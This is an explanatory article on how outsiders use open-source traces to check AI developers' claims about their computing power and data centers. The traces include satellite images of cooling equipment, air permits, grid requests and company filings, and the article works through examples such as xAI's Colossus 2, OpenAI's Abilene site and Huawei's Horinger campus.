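# Open-source signals for checking AI developers' claims about their own capabilities

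## What does it mean to check a developer's claim against public traces?

Developers of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, often announce how much computing power they have, when a new data center will open, or how much of their own work AI now does. Outsiders can seldom go in and check, but they can compare these claims with public traces, meaning information that a developer's activity leaves behind and that anyone can lawfully obtain. Examples include satellite images of building sites, air permits, power contracts, job advertisements, purchasing records and company accounts. Some researchers call these traces open-source signals, a term unrelated to open-source software.

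A case from early 2026 shows most of what such a check involves. On January 17 Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the Grok models, announced that its new data center in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 2, was operational, and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world." Two days later Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Both posts appear in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware story. The cooling equipment on site could handle about 350 megawatts, roughly a third of a gigawatt. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and a data center cannot run for long on more power than its coolers can remove, so counting the fans in a photograph can help check a claim about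 the computers inside.

Epoch expected the Colossus 2 site to reach a gigawatt in May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of the site, puts the power of the computing equipment at 239 megawatts in mid-January, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. Musk's statement was several months early, but there was a real and very fast construction project behind it. Musk's post also promised 1.5 gigawatts in April, a level that Epoch now projects for February 2027. Epoch's own forecasts slipped too. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch had expected the site to pass one gigawatt in February 2026.

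### Units of power and compute

Whether a site has reached a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts, or about what a million American homes use) depends partly on whether one counts IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment draw. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and lighting, and Epoch AI puts it at around 1.3 times IT power. By these estimates, Colossus 2 was below a gigawatt on both measures in January, with 239 megawatts of IT power and about 310 megawatts of facility power. It passed a gigawatt of facility power between the April and June images, but its IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt in June.

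Power is only a stand-in for compute, which means either the calculating capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, which were of a newer type, as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about two and a half each. A developer's figure of 550,000 chips and an analyst's figure of 1.4 million H100-equivalents may therefore refer to the same building.

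Newer chips also do more calculation per watt. By mid-2026 Colossus 2 needed about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 kilowatts at xAI's older Memphis site, calculated from the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An outsider who knows how many megawatts a site uses therefore still has to find out which chips it contains to estimate its compute. H100-equivalents measure peak performance, so the estimate won't show how heavily the chips are used.

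### What developers make claims about

Musk's post made one claim about compute and another about a construction date. These kinds of claims are the easiest to check because they concern large outdoor objects.

Other claims are forecasts, such as that a model will be able to do a researcher's job by a certain year. Present traces cannot confirm a forecast. At most, they can show whether the company is spending and hiring as if it believed the forecast.

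A developer may also state what share of its own work AI does, typically as a percentage of its code. Using AI for the research and engineering that produces new AI is called AI R&D automation. It happens on private computers, so outsiders have to infer it from side effects such as changes in hiring. Claims about safety staff have a different weakness, because the number depends on who counts as safety staff. A company that counts everyone who works on content filters will report far more than one that counts only researchers who study how to keep models under human control.

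Developers also make claims about what their models can do. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, describes xAI's Grok as "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" in its *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of the registration document that a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but when a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word and whatever traces they can find.

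Developers have commercial reasons to shade the truth in all of these statements. A company that appears to be ahead of its rivals will find it easier to raise money, recruit researchers and sign customers. Companies also have reason to hide their plans from competitors, or the size of a power plant from the people who live beside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists changed plans, delays and deliberate obfuscation among the reasons announcements can be wrong, and adds that early announcements may serve as publicity.

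That study's main example is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, reported on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame neared completion only around August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". This problem comes up constantly, because a photograph can contradict a claim only if the claim is precise.

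### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence counts for or against a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. To use it, an observer starts with the odds that seemed right before the evidence came in (the prior odds) and multiplies:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

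Suppose a developer announces that a new data center is running at full power. The developer has a fair record, so an observer gives odds of 2 to 1 that the announcement is true, a probability of 67%. The observer then buys a satellite image. If the announcement is true, the image has only a 5% chance of showing too little cooling equipment for full power, perhaps because some of it is hidden under a roof. If the announcement is false, the chance is 60%. The image does show too little, so the likelihood ratio is 5 ÷ 60, or 1 to 12. The odds fall from 2 to 1 in favor to 6 to 1 against, which leaves a probability of about 14% that the announcement is true.

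If the image had shown enough cooling, the observer would have learned less. The chance of seeing enough cooling is 95% if the announcement is true and 40% if it is false, since builders often install coolers before the chips arrive. The ratio of these chances is about 2.4, which would raise the probability that the announcement is true from 67% to about 83%.

Now suppose that the developer repeats the announcement at a press conference, and that it would do so with a probability of 90% whether the announcement were true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. No amount of such evidence would change them, and much of what circulates about AI companies is evidence of this kind, such as restatements, slides, and photographs of executives in front of server racks.

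The same reasoning explains why the January image of Colossus 2 was strong evidence. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its cooling-based estimate, depending on fan speed. But even twice Epoch's estimate of 350 megawatts is only 700, well short of a gigawatt, so the image would have been very improbable if the site had been running at a gigawatt. If Musk had claimed 600 megawatts, the image would have been almost no help in checking the claim, because 600 is within Epoch's margin of error.

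### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that have about the same consequences for the speaker whether they are true or false. A costly signal is evidence that would be expensive or risky to produce if the claim behind it were false. A company with nothing to lose will make a flattering claim whether or not it is true, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1. When false statements carry a penalty, companies make fewer of them, so a statement becomes evidence that the claim is true.

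SpaceX later made a claim similar to Musk's gigawatt claim in a filing, where statements have legal consequences. The filing still describes the company as the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, but its glossary defines that term as covering facilities "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt. The term therefore describes plans as much as performance. The filing's present figure is about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power for the two Memphis-area sites "collectively", whereas in January Musk had claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2 alone.

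The later figure is plausible. Epoch's estimates of IT power for the two sites add up to about 830 megawatts in April and 1,290 in June, and the filing dates from between the two. (This is not a fully independent check, since Epoch relies on chip and megawatt numbers from SpaceX's filings for some of its own estimates.)

The penalty for error was certainly higher by then. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) is the European counterpart of the American filing. In it, the company and its underwriting banks take responsibility for the contents, and those who put forward the summary face civil liability if it is misleading when read with the rest of the prospectus. The law probably doesn't explain the whole change in wording, since the sites had also grown a great deal since January. Legal caution could also have made the wording vaguer rather than more accurate.

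Physical construction is costly in the literal sense. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, and it is hard to imagine anyone spending that much to support a boast. The spending shows that the company intends to run a very large number of chips, but not that it is right about what the chips will achieve.

In AI governance, the idea that developers should make claims that evidence can test goes back at least to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood, though not certainty, can be assessed using evidence and arguments. They also criticize claims about AI development for often being too vague to assess with public information. Most of their remedies need the developer's help, such as outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, and a laboratory's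 detailed accounting of the compute behind one project. Agreeing to an audit can itself make a claim more credible, since a developer whose claim is false has more to fear from the auditors. Observers can check public traces without the developer's consent, but they are limited to what happens to be visible, which may not be what they most want to know.

### Inputs and abilities

Public traces mostly show a developer's inputs: chips, power, people and money. A capability claim is about what the resulting models can do, so checking it against those inputs requires further assumptions, for example that the developer used the compute for its own models and used it well.

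Memphis again provides an example, this time of a developer not using all the compute at its own sites. Musk's post presented Colossus 2 as a supercomputer for Grok. By August 2026, Epoch AI listed Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of the site alongside SpaceX's own AI business, and since May Anthropic has had an agreement to use all of Colossus 1. Anyone who judged Grok's prospects by the number of coolers in Memphis would have credited xAI with compute that a competitor was renting. Outsiders know of these arrangements because the companies disclosed them. Epoch acknowledges, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it and how much.

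In a related point about arms control, Brundage and colleagues noted that inspectors can count and track chips, whereas ideas, data, code and finished models are so easy to copy that they are a poor gauge of what an organization can do. But according to the Federation of American Scientists study, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that even the number, type and power consumption of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images. The study concedes that nobody can see indoor equipment from orbit but defends imagery for checking visible construction and broadly estimating capacity, a more modest position that seems right.

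### Who does the checking

Epoch AI publishes its data and a description of its methods for free, aiming to inform the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. Its coverage is partial; when it launched its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists, which has also published guides to satellite images of nuclear sites, wants imagery to become one of the tools for verifying future international agreements on AI.

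Commercial analysts sell what they find. The best known in this field is SemiAnalysis, which sells companies subscriptions to a model of the data center industry. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a paid newsletter the firm published in November 2026, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel argued that SpaceX could build about 13 gigawatts in 2027 and reported having identified more than 9 of them. Subscribers to the model received notes on the individual sites. Paying clients give such a firm a reason to be accurate, but people who don't pay can do little to check its work.

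Journalists mostly bring other people's measurements to a wider audience. Campaign groups have a cause to advance, but they sometimes produce the best evidence. The Southern Environmental Law Center had the first Colossus site photographed from the air in March 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, aerial images showed 35 gas turbines by April, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15, and xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. The law center wanted the turbines gone, but anyone could count them in the photographs.

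Several reports of the same finding may rest on a single measurement. The Tom's Hardware story relayed Epoch's analysis, 404 Media's article was about Epoch's work, and someone who had helped build Epoch's database wrote the Federation of American Scientists study. A separate count is much stronger evidence, and one exists for the early months of Colossus 2. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, and Epoch counted 121 in an image from September 8. Both put the cooling capacity at about 200 megawatts.

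## How much computing power does a developer have?

The analysts who counted about 120 chillers at Colossus 2 already knew where to look. Usually an outsider has to find a developer's buildings first, and then estimate megawatts from the coolers, chips from the megawatts, and H100-equivalents from the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this procedure in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and openly reports several mistakes. Each conversion adds some error, and the final estimate is for a whole site, which several developers may share.

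### Finding and recognizing a site

Most leads on data centers come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other firms' databases. Epoch AI first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its analysts knew that some of them were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon data center in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

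From above, a data center building looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so the analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, are also boxes, but they stand in rows beside the building and have no fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually an open gray slab in the United States, with boxes and cables on it. Chinese operators often put a building over theirs, and the Federation of American Scientists study also mentions indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates. The study adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

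That study is more pessimistic than Epoch about finding data centers from scratch with satellite imagery. It describes the imagery as poorly suited to the task because the buildings can be too generic to identify. The Madison County case doesn't really contradict this, since the analysts started with a county, a company and a known building for comparison.

Cost also limits how widely anyone can search. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free, frequent images at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

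### Dating the construction

Large data centers open in stages, so an estimate of compute applies only to a particular date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings around the end of May 2024. By late June 2025, the first building had its chillers. An image from September 26 showed cars parked in neat rows beside Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. A few days later, Crusoe, the company that built the campus, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI concluded that Building 1 was fully running and Building 2 was not, although Crusoe's first phase included both.

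A building can look finished for some time before its chips are running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars outside than the first two. On April 22, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which is what two buildings would use. Epoch based its estimate mainly on this statement, dating the opening of the next two buildings to May 23 to allow a month after Oracle's post. The Federation of American Scientists study would give the cars little weight, since vehicles show only that staff are probably on site.

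Some of the dates are even less certain. The record lists all eight buildings as running from November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of IT power. The date for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of that power, is based on a comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and the analysts estimated that Building 3 had needed seven more months from that point. That would mean Building 3 opened in April, but the same record gives late May. Using the later date would move the last two buildings to late November. The discrepancy is small, but it would matter to someone checking a claim about how much computing power OpenAI had on a particular day.

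### Reading permits

Unlike images, permits mostly describe what a company intends to build. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. It may also give the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, and may include blueprints, as the application for the first two Abilene buildings does. For Building 2, a separate filing with the Texas licensing department gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls. That was consistent with the images, in which the building looked unfinished in September and finished by mid-January.

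The combined capacity of a site's backup generators used to be a fairly good estimate of its peak power, because a company that wants them to carry the whole site through a power cut needs the two to be close. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Suppose an application lists 40 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. The site might need 100 megawatts at its peak, or it might need 250, with a plan to shut down most of the chips in an outage. In the second case, an analyst who relied on the generators alone would underestimate peak power by a factor of 2.5.

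Permits also go out of date as companies change their plans, and many local governments do not put them online. Where both permits and images are available, analysts usually take the plans from the permits and use the images to see how much has been built.

### From coolers to megawatts

To estimate power, analysts first work out how much heat one cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts capacity from features visible in an image: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

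IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the coolers also remove, so their capacity lies somewhere between the IT power and the facility power. The peak overhead is the ratio of the facility's maximum power to its maximum IT power. By default, Epoch uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These values are higher than the yearly averages that companies publish (Google's was 1.09 in 2025) because a site has to cope with the hottest day of the year.

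At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute for the same equipment. At the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, that flow implies about 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than one percent.

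The Omaha example covers only the first step. Estimating IT power also requires knowing the cooling overhead. If that is between 1 and Google's peak overhead of 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling could serve about 175 to 210 megawatts of IT equipment. These figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

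### From megawatts to chips

Chips use only part of the IT power. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and there is further equipment outside the AI servers. Based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system with 72 AI chips, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chip itself by about 1.74 to cover all of this:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × 1.74)

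SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists a rated power of 1,200 watts for each chip in the system. With overhead, each chip needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts, so a building with 100 megawatts of IT power can power 100,000,000 ÷ 2,088, or about 48,000 chips.

Nvidia's data sheets give the speeds needed to convert these to H100-equivalents. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops for the 72 chips in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that Epoch believes most large training runs use. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) That is ten petaflops per chip, but it assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles peak speed by skipping some calculations and that developers seldom use in training. Without sparsity, each chip reaches five petaflops. The H100 reaches 3.958 petaflops with sparsity and 1.979 without. Each newer chip therefore counts as 5 ÷ 1.979, or about 2.5 H100s, and the whole building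 as about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

An analyst can easily be wrong by a factor of two, for example by forgetting to halve one of the two speeds or by misunderstanding what a company means by a "GB200". Nvidia uses that name for a package of two AI chips, but in Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who speak of 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 single chips.

The 1.74 is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis allows 1.87 kilowatts per chip for everything, including a share of the cooling. At that rate, the same 100 megawatts would support about 53,000 chips, and more if cooling were excluded to match Epoch's definition of IT power. Abilene fits the higher allowance of 2.088 kilowatts per chip better. Epoch assumes Building 1 there has 50,000 chips, which would need 104 megawatts at the higher rate, and Crusoe reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building.

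The type of chip usually matters more than the overhead. If the same building contained H100s, which draw up to 700 watts, the formula would give about 82,000 chips, with a third less compute than the newer ones would provide. Companies sometimes say which chips they have installed, but more often analysts have to infer this from the date the building opened and from estimates of which chips its owner had bought by then. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold, so it would expect a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 to contain Nvidia's B200.

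H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic may also understate how fast newer chips can run finished models, which often need only 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200 chip as twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's H100 sheet has no 4-bit entry. For serving customers, the GB200's advantage over the H100 could therefore be about five to one instead of 2.5 to one.

### How accurate are the estimates?

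Epoch AI reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

The evidence for this accuracy is decent but thin. The analysts learned the true cooling capacity in two cases, including Omaha, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, they compared the model's results with other reference values, such as estimates based on a known number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118% of those values. But the largest errors were greater before the analysts tuned the model using the reference data. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the tuning, and the model could do worse on unfamiliar equipment.

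When a site has several sources, analysts can compare them. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch chose 147 as the most consistent. That range is narrow for this kind of work, but across eight buildings the total could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts.

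In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI points out that this is exactly six times the 103 megawatts of IT power per building that Crusoe had reported. The match confirms how many buildings Oracle was counting and that its megawatts were IT power. It is weaker evidence of the true power, because two partners in the same project may be using the same design figure.

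At Colossus 2, a company's figure can be compared with the outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* attributes at least 830 megawatts of server power to the site in mid-June 2026, based on SpaceX's stock market filing. Servers are only part of the IT equipment, and adding Epoch's usual 14% for the rest gives 946 megawatts of IT power, the figure in its main record of the site. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the on-site power generation about 900. The cooling estimate is about a tenth lower than 946, which is well within the expected error, and it supports SpaceX's figure to about that precision.

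The Federation of American Scientists study used a different method at the older Memphis site, Colossus 1. The local utility had published an image marking one planned substation as 150 megawatts. A third, unmarked substation was about the same size, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150. The utility later announced 142 megawatts from the first substation, 8 from a small existing one, and 150 more to come, which supported this estimate. The comparison worked because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation nearby. For the same site, the study quotes a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts from Epoch's cooling method, against a published 300. An image alone can leave a range that wide, but permits, chip data and company filings help narrow it.

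### Misread and invisible coolers

The statistical model for cooling works only if the analyst knows what kind of cooler is in the picture. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. As a result, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. The analysts noticed the mistake because the estimate was absurd. They might well have missed a similar mistake that led to an overestimate of 50%.

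Fairwater's capacity has remained difficult to estimate. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027 and warned that the site's figures were more speculative than those for other sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, projects about 2.3 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the later figure is IT power and the earlier one was probably facility power. With an overhead of 1.2 to 1.4, the newer projection comes to between 2.7 and 3.2 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch lists the cooling model among its sources for Abilene but not for Wisconsin.

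Amazon's standard buildings pose the opposite problem because they have no obvious fans outside. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, so analysts have to rely on permits, company statements and what they know about Amazon's chips. Epoch expects this kind of building to become less practical as chips get hotter. For now the gap is serious, because Amazon is among the largest owners of AI data centers. Its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any site in the database, an estimated 1,037 megawatts.

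Other sensors may help. Epoch sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to see whether a site is running and what equipment it has. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests trying satellites that detect heat, and mentions one launched in March 2026 whose pixels each cover 3.5 meters. That resolution should be enough to pick out a warm building but not to count fans.

### Huawei's Horinger site

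Much of this depends on paperwork that American local governments put online. Analysts have less of it in China and rely more on images and assumptions about chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone had few or no rooftop cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out. The model's estimate for the remaining four buildings, which had dense cooling equipment, was 286 megawatts of IT power.

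To find out whether the buildings were running, the researchers looked for moving fans. A satellite camera may record different colors at slightly different moments, so moving objects appear with colored ghosts around them. The researchers saw these ghosts on several cooling towers, and another image showed what looked like water vapor above at least one tower. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, the closest thing to a permit was a local government notice from September 2026 about its completion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds three months for installing the servers, which gives an estimated opening in late December.

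The same record lists 170 megawatts of IT power for the site in November 2026. This is lower than the cooling capacity of the three running buildings because Epoch multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. The adjustment is reasonable, but Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average.

Cottier and Bye then inferred the number of chips of each type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. To check plausibility, they compared the 910C estimate with the 907,000 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Horinger's share would be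 about 11%, which is possible for a flagship site.

The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate would not help much in checking a claim by Huawei that it had, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger. It does support the comparison Cottier and Bye wanted to make with Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 14 times the estimate for Horinger, and even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only an eighth as many as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also looked for larger sites in China's main data center regions and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

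Horinger also shows how misleading megawatts can be when sites use different chips. The last column below shows each site's IT power divided by its compute, using Epoch's estimates.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
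| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak performance. A Chinese developer and an American one could therefore both truthfully announce a gigawatt and have very different amounts of compute.

### From sites to a developer's total

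Adding up a developer's known sites gives an incomplete total, because many sites are missing from public databases. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage rose from 15% in November 2025 to 44%, at 86 sites, by September 2026. By December the database included 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

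The database focuses on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many data centers under 100 megawatts have never been in the news, so the missing half is not a random sample. If a developer claims more compute than its known sites could hold, the rest may be in data centers that nobody has catalogued. Outsiders can check a claim about one named site much more reliably.

Establishing who uses a site is often harder than measuring it. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies. The terms for a particular data center are often secret, and an observer can't tell from its coolers who is renting the chips.

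Epoch's records are often tentative about which companies use a site. OpenAI and Microsoft are "likely" users of the Wisconsin site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers one of the two Chinese sites that may be larger than Horinger. It lists the chips' power as 221 megawatts and their performance as 123,000 H100-equivalents, but describes them as only "possibly" ByteDance's.

Anthropic's total computing power across three large sites depends heavily on how one of them is divided among its tenants. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100-equivalents. If it also has all of New Carlisle, which Epoch AI lists under both Anthropic's and Amazon's names, the two sites together give it about 1.1 million. Anthropic is also one of three users of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI doesn't give their shares. Depending on Anthropic's share, its total across the three sites could be anywhere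 from about 1.1 million to nearly 2.2 million. This twofold uncertainty is larger than the usual error in measuring a site's capacity.

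## What do power contracts, grid requests and generators reveal?

An outsider who knows how much power can reach a site can put an upper limit on the number of chips running there. This check is largely separate from counting coolers and relies more on documents. Companies leave documents at every stage, from the first inquiry to a utility to the day the generators start, and some of these commit a company to far more than others.

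### From a grid request to a running generator

The weakest evidence is a request in an interconnection queue, the list of power plants and large users waiting to connect to a grid. A would-be builder, or the local utility on its behalf, sends the grid operator a location, a number of megawatts and a date. The builder usually pays for a study and commits to little else. For large users, grid operators tend to publish totals without names, so the public can seldom tell which requests belong to a particular AI developer.

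A signed connection agreement is much firmer evidence than a grid request, because the customer agrees to pay for substations and lines and often puts up money that it loses if it walks away. The utility keeps the agreement, and outsiders mostly learn of it when a regulator reviews a new power line or a city-owned utility reports to its board. Until the agreement is signed, an expansion plan may lack the power it needs. In January 2025 the Memphis utility warned that it might not be able to supply xAI's planned expansion of the first Colossus, as Mathews reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty...* (2025).

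Under a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy electricity from a power producer, often for ten or twenty years. Either side may announce the deal, and a publicly traded producer may describe it in its accounts. The power plant can be a wind farm hundreds of miles away, so the agreement doesn't show where the buyer's chips are. A large customer may instead sign a special contract with its local utility, on terms that ordinary customers don't get. The utility normally files this contract with the state's utility commission, where anyone can look up the case.

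Companies usually need an air permit to generate their own power or run backup generators. The state or county regulator often posts the application for public comment. Mississippi's regulator, for example, is considering 50 diesel backup generators, totaling 150 megawatts, for a data center in Rankin County (Harress 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

A permit doesn't oblige anyone to build, so it is a weaker financial commitment than a twenty-year contract, but it is useful as evidence because it usually describes particular machines. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) quotes an exception, an application for Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico that lists two makes of turbine "depending on availability for purchase".

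The firmest evidence is a generator that is visibly running. No company files this evidence, so the public depends on people who hire aircraft or fly drones to collect it.

### Speculative requests in Texas

In April 2026 ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, over 87% of them from data centers. The grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who report these figures, judge 311 gigawatts to be speculative load, which they call "phantom" demand, meaning grid capacity requested for data centers that nobody is likely to build.

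Data centers account for about 357 of the 410 gigawatts. If all the phantom demand is in that group, only about 46 gigawatts, or 13%, belongs to projects that the analysts take seriously. An observer who knows only that a data center is in the queue should then put the odds at nearly 7 to 1 against its being a serious project (counting by megawatts, since the analysts do not give the number of projects). Outsiders cannot check the figure of 311 gigawatts for phantom demand. It comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells, and it appears in an article where the firm argues that its model is better than cheaper ones. But the broad conclusion hardly depends on the exact number, because meeting every request would take almost five more grids the size of the present one.

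Speculative requests are common because filing one is cheap and a place in the queue can be valuable, for example by helping a landowner attract a buyer. A builder may also file requests for the same project in several places and build it in only one.

The Texas legislature tried to discourage this in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept terms that let the grid operator cut their consumption in an emergency. They must also tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

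Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings then began to slow, but they give no figures, and the queue was still nearly five times the record peak when they wrote. By their count, requests across the United States rose from over 500 gigawatts in December 2025 to over 1,000 gigawatts by June 2026, so any slowdown in Texas was not part of a national one.

The fee is probably the least effective part of the law. For a one-gigawatt campus it comes to $100,000, or $100 per megawatt, while construction costs tens of billions of dollars. The site control requirement should deter more people, since a builder who files in five places now needs rights to land in all five. Even so, a developer's claim to have "requested" several gigawatts in Texas is almost no evidence of how much compute it will have.

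### Contracts with the terms blacked out

A special contract with a utility should be much better evidence, but its most informative parts are often secret. Utilities commonly ask the commission to protect the price, the minimum payments and the terms for leaving early as trade secrets, and file a public version with those terms blacked out. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a study for Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about data centers' rates. Their main concern was whether ordinary customers end up subsidizing technology companies. They also found that regulators often approve special contracts in short orders with little explanation, so the decision may not help an outsider who cannot read the contract.

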